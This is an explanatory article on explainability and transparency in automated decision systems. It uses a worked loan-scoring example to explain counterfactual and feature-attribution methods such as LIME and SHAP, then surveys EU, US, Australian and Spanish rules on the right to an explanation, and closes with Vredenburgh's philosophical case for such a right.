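# Explainability and transparency in AI decision systems, and the values those systems serve

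## What it means for a decision system to be explainable and transparent

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or bail. Some of this software is a short points formula, and some is a statistical model with millions of internal numbers. A decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or produces scores or recommendations that someone uses to make them, together with the people and rules around it. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the organisation or official that uses the system and is accountable for the decision.

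Transparency is the availability of information about a decision system: that an organisation uses it, how developers built it, how well it performs and how it reached a decision. Explainability is the degree to which a decision-maker can tell someone, accurately and in terms that person understands, why the system produced an output. A system can easily have one without the other. For example, a lender could publish all its code and a refused applicant might still not understand why they were refused. People in the field also use the terms loosely. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter of the European Central Bank's supervisors, reported on workshops with 13 banks that use AI and found that the banks defined explainability in different ways.

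### One loan, part by part

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with this formula and approves at 5 or more:

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments − 1 × home moves in the past year

An applicant earns €40,000, has one missed payment on record and has moved once. The score is 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, and the lender refuses the application.

The three numbers that go into the formula are the inputs. Somebody chose them. The income might come from a payslip, and the missed payment from a credit bureau, whose record may be wrong. The formula is the model. To set its weights, developers usually take the records of past loans and look for the weights that best predict a measurable outcome, called the target variable, such as whether a borrower fell three months behind within two years. The target variable is a stand-in for what the lender cares about, which is roughly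 whether the loan will make money. Bias can enter at this step because designers have to translate an objective into something they can measure, according to *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

The next part is the threshold of 5, which the data don't determine. A lender willing to take more risk could set it at 4 and approve the same applicant with the same score. Finally, a human may review the result. Here, a loan officer sees the score of 4 and can still approve the loan. If the officer's judgement has real weight, the ICO expects the decision-maker to explain how and why the officer reached it, as well as explaining the score.

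When a loan applicant asks why they were refused, several answers are true: the credit bureau reported a missed payment, the model gives missed payments a lot of weight, the lender set the cutoff at 5, and the loan officer saw no reason to make an exception. Most technical work on explanation deals only with the model.

### Two ways to explain the refusal

Taylor (2023) admits in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that philosophers agree on little about explanation, but needs only two modest claims to discuss automated decisions. An explanation can name factors that made a difference to the outcome, and it has to suit the person who wants it and their purpose. The two common ways to explain a score are different attempts to name such factors.

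A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its standard form: the person got this score because certain variables had these values, and if those values had been different, with everything else held constant, the score would have been different. In the loan example, €5,000 more income would have brought approval (9 − 3 − 1 = 5), and so would not having moved home (8 − 3 = 5). A clean payment record would have brought the score to 7. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest sufficient change as the ideal, the "closest possible world" in which the decision goes the other way. They add that several different counterfactuals often help more than the nearest one alone, since the nearest may involve something the person cannot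 change.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. It needs a point of comparison, such as an average applicant with €50,000, half a missed payment and half a move, who scores 10 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 8. The refused applicant scores four points lower. For a simple formula like this one, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

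| Input | Weight × (value − average) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (4 − 5) | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 × (1 − 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Home moves | −1 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.5 |

The home move has the smallest share, yet the lender would have approved the application without it. Both can be true because the attribution measures the distance to an average applicant, at 8, while the counterfactual measures the distance to the threshold, at 5. But an applicant who reads the table as a list of things to change will be misled.

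The shares also depend on the comparison. If the same applicant is compared with someone who earns the same €40,000 but has no missed payments or moves, and who therefore also scores 8, missed payments account for −3 and the move for −1, and income no longer contributes. The formula and the four-point gap have not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, argue that every attribution rests on such choices and means little unless the reader knows them. They also warn against reading an attribution as a statement about causes, for example about what would happen if the applicant earned more.

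That warning matters for recourse, which is what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. A counterfactual shows applicants where they need to get to but not how to get there, a distinction that *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) takes from earlier research. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €45,000 in another city and moves house to take it. The score is now 9 − 3 − 2 = 4, and the lender refuses again, although staying put for a year would have led to approval.

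Contestability is a separate property, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and get it reversed. If the missed payment was a bank's clerical error, the applicant's score should have been 7. A lender that mentions only the home move, because it is the smallest change that would change the decision, gives this applicant useless advice and no reason to check the payment record.

### A thousand trees instead of a formula

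Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a thousand decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart. At each fork, it compares one input with a fixed value, such as whether income is above €42,000, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a number. The model adds up or averages the numbers from all the trees. Tree-based models were the main type used for credit scoring in the supervisors' small sample of banks.

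With one tree, the lender could explain a decision by printing the applicant's path through the forks. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that this doesn't help with many trees. If the model had a thousand trees, the applicant would receive a thousand paths. Such a system is opaque, meaning that nobody can read the reasons for an output from the system itself. The lender therefore needs a post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces.

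Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the loan decision, LIME generates several thousand variants of the applicant, such as one with €43,000, one with no move, and one with two missed payments and a lower income. It runs each variant through the trees, records the score, and weights the variant by how closely it resembles the real applicant. It then fits a short weighted sum, much like the lender's old formula, to the recorded scores, so that errors on close variants count most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If f is the lender's model, g the simple one and π(z) the closeness of variant z to the applicant, LIME chooses g to make the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² small, with a penalty that keeps g short. Using 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under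 three seconds on a laptop.

LIME's approximation should hold for this applicant and similar ones but may be badly wrong for others. If the trees' output changes abruptly even among similar applicants, no linear formula will fit it well, though the size of the remaining error can at least be used to detect the poor fit.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Begin with no information about the applicant, so that the expected score is the average one. Reveal the inputs one at a time, and each time credit the change in the expected score to the input just revealed. Do this for every possible order and average the results. In the lender's old formula the order makes no difference. In trees it often does. Suppose that, at an income of €40,000, the trees give the following scores:

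| | No home move | One home move |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 8 | 8 |
| One missed payment | 6 | 4 |

The person with the clean record starts at 8. If the missed payment comes first, it lowers the score by 2 points, and the move then lowers it by another 2. If the move comes first, it doesn't change the score, and the missed payment then lowers it by 4. Averaged over the two orders, the missed payment's contribution is −3 and the move's is −1.

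Those are exactly the shares that the old formula gave for the same comparison. Yet in the formula everyone who moves loses a point, while in the trees only people who have also missed a payment lose any points. One number per input cannot show this difference, so Lundberg and colleagues proposed a further set of values for pairs of inputs.

The general formula, for an input i among d inputs, is

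$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of splitting the output into shares has three properties at once: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. The proof leaves open what "expected" should mean. One can fill in the unknown inputs from any past applicants, or only from past applicants who match on the known ones. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when the inputs are unrelated to one another, which income and missed payments rarely are.

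The number of sets doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted regression. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a method that uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly. They estimated that low-noise sampling on their kidney-disease data would have taken almost two days of processor time for the basic shares and over three years for the pairs.

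A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact method. Trees compare inputs only with fixed values, so if no tree splits income between €38,000 and €44,000, every income in that range leads to the same score. Each input therefore reduces to a finite list of ranges, and the search looks for the combination of ranges that passes the threshold with the smallest total change. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much a €1,000 rise in income counts against one home move. The user can also fix what the applicant cannot change, such as age, and exclude combinations that hardly any real applicant has.

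Many tools take shortcuts because there are far too many combinations to try one by one. Khouna and colleagues report that these shortcuts regularly overshoot, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. A tool might tell an applicant who needed another €5,000 that they needed another €50,000. Their exact method took a median of about 3.4 seconds for a model with 100 trees on a standard German credit dataset, but only 68% of its answers described a plausible applicant. Requiring every answer to do so raised the time to about 12 seconds.

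LIME and Kernel SHAP require only the ability to run the model on made-up cases, while the exact search requires access to the model's trees. A refused applicant normally has neither, and so depends on the lender to produce the explanation. Whether that explanation accurately describes the model is a separate, disputed question.

### One case, the whole model, and models people can read

Each of these explains a single case, and researchers call such explanations local. A global explanation describes the whole model. The lender's formula is its own global explanation because it shows how the factors compare for every applicant. A missed payment lowers the score by the same amount as a €15,000 drop in income, and a home move by the same amount as a €5,000 drop. Anyone who thinks the formula penalises home moves too heavily for people in short-term rentals can then object. The applicant's own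 shares of −2, −1.5 and −0.5 do not show these comparisons.

Collecting explanations of many single cases can show how an opaque model behaves overall. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model of mortality risk in 14,407 people and found rare risk factors that strongly affect the predictions for the few people who have them. Sometimes a single case is enough to reveal a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages into Christian and atheist and was right on 94% of unseen messages. For one message, LIME attributed the classification mainly to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

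Researchers call a model interpretable when it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, built a programme on the difference between a model that people can read from the start and an opaque one explained afterwards. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, counts logistic regression, a standard statistical formula in credit scoring, as interpretable, but only for someone with a certain expertise. Size matters too, because nobody could follow a weighted sum of a thousand inputs, even though it is as simple in form as the credit-scoring formula.

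SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, has a readable scoring model in large-scale daily use. In March 2026 it cut its criteria from 250 to 12, one of which is the age of a person's current address (IamExpat, *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*). Each criterion carries points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999 that SCHUFA shows to both the person and the company. SCHUFA says people can work out the score themselves without statistical expertise. Even so, vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected cases of people whose rating had dropped although nothing in their finances had changed, and one of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. This person can learn from the points table how the new score is calculated, but not why the rule changed or why an old address deserves points at all.

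### What is hidden, and from whom

The SCHUFA complaints show why it matters to specify what a system is transparent about. The lender in the example could be transparent about use by telling applicants that software scores them. It could be transparent about design by publishing the inputs, the target variable and the origin of the data. Transparency about performance would involve publishing how many people with each score went on to repay, and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. Transparency about a single decision would mean telling the applicant that they scored 4, and why. A decision-maker can supply any of these and withhold the rest. A lender that gives every applicant a careful account of their score may never have checked whether people who score 4 actually default. The ICO similarly distinguishes explanations of process, which cover how an organisation designed and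 governs its system, from explanations of outcome, which cover one result. It wants organisations to consider both.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises and extends to the governance of AI. The first is secrecy, as when the lender keeps its formula to itself to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, as when the lender publishes the formula as computer code and the applicant cannot read code. The third is scale. Even experts cannot follow a model made of a thousand decision trees, so publishing it and teaching people to read code are not enough. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) emphasises this point in its reading of Burrell.

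Burrell separated the three kinds of opacity because each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure or an auditor with access addresses secrecy, plain language and education address technical illiteracy, and an after-the-fact explanation or a simpler model addresses scale. The popular phrase "black box" blurs these distinctions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines it to include both models too complicated for a human to understand and models that are merely proprietary. A proprietary model may be as simple as the loan formula, in which case its owner could quickly end the opacity by disclosing it.

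People also need different information depending on their role. The person affected by a decision needs to see the inputs, to check them for errors, as well as the reasons for the result in plain language and the name of someone who can review it. The loan officer needs to know how often the score is wrong and what it leaves out, such as the fact that a borrower missed a payment while in hospital, because people who work with such scores can rely on them too much or dismiss them too readily.

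An explanation of one refusal is almost useless to an auditor. Taylor observes that judging fairness requires knowing how a system applies its criteria across a population. An auditor therefore needs records of thousands of decisions, the target variable and preferably the chance to run the model on test cases. The public has broader questions about whether a bank or a welfare agency uses such a system at all, for what purpose, with what error rate and at whose expense. Citizens can answer these without seeing any individual applicant's score.

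## What the law requires decision-makers to tell people

In the European Union, a refused applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, such as banks, employers, welfare agencies and credit bureaus.

Article 13 requires a controller that collects data from a person to give them certain facts at that point. Article 14 places a similar duty on a controller that gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit bureau. Article 15 lets people ask for the information themselves. All three articles use the same wording on automated decisions. The controller must disclose that it makes them and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with their significance and expected consequences for the person.

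Article 22 of the GDPR determines which decisions are covered. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

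The word "solely" excludes many decisions. If the lender in the earlier example automatically refuses everyone who scores below 5, Article 22 applies. If a loan officer weighs the applicant's score of 4 against the rest of the file and then refuses, the lender can argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic to the applicant.

### The early dispute over a right to explanation

None of these articles uses the word "explanation", though recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists an explanation among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

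In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed the following year. They argued that the legislators had left explanation out of the binding text, and that the wording about "logic" covered less than people hoped. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller usually has to inform people before it makes a decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. They reasoned that Article 15 should have the same meaning because it has the same wording. On that reading, the loan applicant could learn that the lender looks at income, missed payments and home moves, but not why they scored 4.

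Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 contain "a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not". They proposed judging the information by its function, so that it must at least enable people to exercise their other rights. People can hardly use a right to contest a decision if they don't know what to contest. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, later reasoned similarly, after first settling whose decision a credit score is.

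### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau. The lender can then say that its own staff made the decision, and the bureau can say that it only supplied a number. A German applicant faced this problem after a lender refused a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and weights as a trade secret.

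The case became the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) noted. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bureau, which knows how the score was produced, would owe no explanation, and the lender, which might owe one, wouldn't have the information.

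The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle. It applies even if nobody invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. A credit bureau whose scores lenders follow closely therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

The CJEU gave no percentage to define how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score. The Wiesbaden court had told it that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, which made the case fairly easy to decide. It is harder to say whether a lender meets the standard if its officers approve a third of applicants with low scores.

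### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, but lost in October 2019.

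The agency then told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already said enough. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it had sent her also showed a very good credit standing, although the operator had received an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

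CK went back to court, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

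In February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated decision mechanism works and of its result in the person's own case. To reach this conclusion, the court first compared translations of "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important, while the English and German also suggest that people should understand it. The court read the phrase as carrying all these meanings. It also reasoned that people need the information mainly to express a view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

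The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", even when the system is complex. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, adds that she must also be able to understand how the agency used them. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court therefore rejected the idea, implicit in the expert's list, that more disclosure is always a better explanation.

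As an alternative, it suggested that a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that another €5,000 of income would have brought approval. But the Vienna court remains free to ask for more, and the suggestion concerns profiling of the kind in CK's case.

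CK had good reason to think the agency's account was false, and a counterfactual wouldn't have solved that problem. Under the CJEU's ruling, she can demand the credit profile the operator received. She can also check her input data under a separate part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves. If the real profile differs from the one the agency showed her, the agency must explain the difference. The court didn't give everyone the list of other people's scores that the expert had wanted for verification. Whether explanations of this kind really enable people to object remains contested.

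Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was trade secrecy, and Austrian law normally denied access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. Trade secrets and other people's data deserve protection, but a state can't decide in advance how to balance them against the right of access, and protecting them shouldn't leave the person with no information. A controller that wants to withhold something must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

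This makes it riskier for companies to claim trade secrecy. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) points out that a company that invokes a trade secret may now have to show it to a regulator without knowing what safeguards will apply, and that some may prefer not to invoke it. CMS also thinks the debate about whether the right exists is over. On the day of the judgment, the campaign group NOYB filed a complaint in Sweden against a bank that had cited trade secrecy when refusing to disclose the logic behind a mortgage rate.

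### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right applies only when software makes a decision alone or someone closely follows its score. Two later EU laws drop that condition. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, however small its part. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, stresses that the article covers decisions with a human in the loop. Under either law, a lender whose loan officer reviews each score would have to give applicants an explanation.

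The Consumer Credit Directive protects consumers who apply for credit, though not for mortgages, which have their own directive. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers creditworthiness assessments, but not the detection of financial fraud, and it extends to other fields that Annex III lists as high-risk, including recruitment, decisions about workers, life and health insurance, and public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A points formula whose weights a bank's staff had set by hand would fall within the directive but probably outside Article 86, because the AI Act governs only AI systems.

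The directive and Article 86 also differ in what people must be told. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, the directive lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and have the creditor review both the assessment and the decision. Under Article 86, the organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't provide for a review, and its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

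Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and those national rules apply from 20 November 2026.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the classification of high-risk systems and the main obligations for them (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, partly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that provisions the amendment doesn't address keep their dates. Formally, then, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

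In practice, Article 86 may have almost nothing to apply to. The rules that make a system "high-risk" don't apply for another year. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that a bank could launch a credit model in 2026, leave it unchanged and never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A court might read Article 86 more generously, and CMS reported in March 2025 that a national court had already referred questions about it to the CJEU. For now, the directive and the GDPR are more useful to a borrower who is refused credit in the EU.

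### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a case about taxi drivers. It is the largest fine so far for breaking these rules, and the second-largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

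Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber.

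The Dutch authority found that Uber had made decisions that Article 22 prohibits and had failed to give drivers the information that Article 13 requires. The European Data Protection Board's official notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists the two kinds of breach separately. Giving drivers clearer information would have fixed only the breach of Article 13.

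Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, and said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. The figure of 126 also leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total for those, so outsiders can't yet judge how many people the fine concerns.

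The dispute is largely about whether a human took part in the decision, and when. This creates an incentive to add a human reviewer, but one who approves whatever the software proposes would do little for drivers.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, but it required lenders to give reasons long before the GDPR existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to both human and automated decisions. A lender that refuses an application normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

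Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender has to name the factor but not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The commentary also describes ways to choose which reasons to give for a score, and these resemble feature attribution. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people at or just above the passing score. In the loan example, the first comparison ranks income first, as in the earlier table of shares. For the second, suppose people who just pass average €35,000 in income, 0.4 missed payments and 0.5 home moves. Their average score is 7 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 5.3. Compared with them, the applicant is 1 point ahead on income but 1.8 behind on missed payments and 0.5 behind on moves. The notice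 would then list missed payments and home moves but not income, and either notice is acceptable.

In 2022 and 2023, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on lenders' use of opaque models. Under this guidance, lenders couldn't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, or tick the closest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders that use opaque models must still give specific reasons. But the bureau no longer has a published position on what counts as specific for these models, and lenders have less reason to expect it to check.

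### Colorado and California from January 2027

Two states are adding rules that go beyond credit. Colorado passed a broad AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024, but replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, before it took effect. California has written detailed regulations under its existing privacy act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two sets of rules, which both take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Colorado's law also covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

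California's and Colorado's rules differ most in how much the software must contribute to a decision before they apply. California's rules apply only if a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply if the output materially influences the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A lender whose loan officer reviews every score in the way California requires would therefore fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's would still apply if the scores materially influenced the decisions.

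Colorado's law also applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. California's covers only businesses that have yearly revenue above about $28 million, hold personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. California's privacy act also exempts data that federal financial privacy law already governs, including much of what people give a bank when they apply for a loan.

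In Colorado, an organisation must first tell people that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal or other adverse outcome, it must describe the decision in plain language, including the part the tool played. The person can then ask how to correct personal data that are factually wrong, but they can't correct opinions, predictions or scores.

California requires businesses to tell people more before the decision: which categories of data affect the output, what role a human has and what happens to people who opt out. The business must offer either that opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It need not offer either for some tools that only assess ability for hiring or admission, if they work without unlawful discrimination. After the decision, people can ask what the system is for, what the parameters and output were in their own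 case, and how the business used the output.

### General notices in Australia and Spain

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy act must include information in their privacy policies about computer programs that make or inform decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests, according to the privacy regulator's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (OAIC, 2026). The duty is broad because "inform" covers a score that a human reviews. But a privacy policy is the same for everyone, so a refused loan applicant could learn from it that the lender uses software for such decisions, and with what kinds of data, but not how the software assessed them.

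Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, requires employers to tell workers in writing that an automated system exists. If the system contributes to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain its criteria and operating rules (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). They must give new employees this information before they start work and answer requests from existing employees within 30 working days. The decree covers employment relationships, so job applicants rejected by software have to rely on EU law instead.

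### What a refused applicant can demand

For a person whom a lender has just turned down, the rules compare as follows.

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can learn | What the applicant can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Software decides alone, or the lender draws strongly on a score | Which data counted and how, perhaps as a counterfactual; a copy of the data | Obtain human intervention, give a view, contest the decision |
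| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing plays any part in the assessment | Its logic, risks and effect on the decision | Obtain human intervention, give a view, request a review |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | The decision rests on a high-risk AI system; little practical reach before December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No review under this article |
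| US: federal credit law | Any refusal of credit | The principal reasons | Dispute errors in the credit report |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The output materially influences the refusal | A plain description of the decision and the tool's role | Ask for the correction of factual errors |
| California, from January 2027 | Software replaces the human decision at a covered business, with much bank data exempt | The purpose, parameters, output and use of the output | Use an opt-out or appeal to a human |
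| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | A program makes or informs a significant decision | A general description in the privacy policy | Nothing new |
| Spain: workplace decree | An employer uses automated systems for its workers | Nothing about a loan | Rely on the EU rules |

In the United States, the applicant who scored 4 because a bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment would get a notice that lists missed payments among the main reasons, under either method of comparison, and would know what to check. If the lender found the missed payment in a credit report, it must also name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry. But federal law doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider the refusal, so the applicant has to correct the record and apply again.

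In the EU, the lender might offer only the counterfactual about the home move, which would not reveal the error. The applicant would also have to ask for the underlying data and find the false entry. They could then require a person at the lender to review the decision.

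## The view that people are owed an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools, where only 8% of eighth graders were performing at grade level in maths. It introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT to find its weakest teachers, and used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. The system included a complex, proprietary model from the firm Mathematica Policy Research. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had seen colleagues fired, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

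Bax's complaint would still be valid even if no law required an explanation and most of the dismissed teachers were bad at their jobs. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who recounts the case in *The Right to Explanation* (2021), tries to explain what is wrong with such a system. Her argument is the one that later authors have mostly built on or attacked.

### From an interest to a right

People don't have a right to everything that would be useful to them. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may choose to do, and sets three conditions for one. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And it must impose a burden that nobody affected, including the decision-makers, could reasonably reject.

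The interest is in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests and values to those who make the rules, plan by the rules to get what they want, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Washington's teachers were poorly placed to do any of this. They couldn't argue that the model rewarded the wrong things, because they didn't know what it rewarded. They couldn't work out how to change their teaching to score better the next year. If a score was based on another class's results, the teacher had no way to notice. Planning also depends on being able to correct mistakes, since it makes little sense to spend three years earning a qualification if an error could wipe out the benefit.

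Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid. In a hierarchy, some people set rules and penalties for others, and knowledge of how things work is scattered across many offices. Those at the top may abuse their position, and even well-meaning ones know little about the people below them. These risks alone wouldn't justify a burdensome right, because hierarchies also get a great deal done. The complaint becomes serious when people can't reasonably stay out, either because the institution coerces them or because it provides something they can hardly do without, such as credit. A tennis club can keep its admission rules vague, but a criminal court has to make its rules clear, because punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the law.

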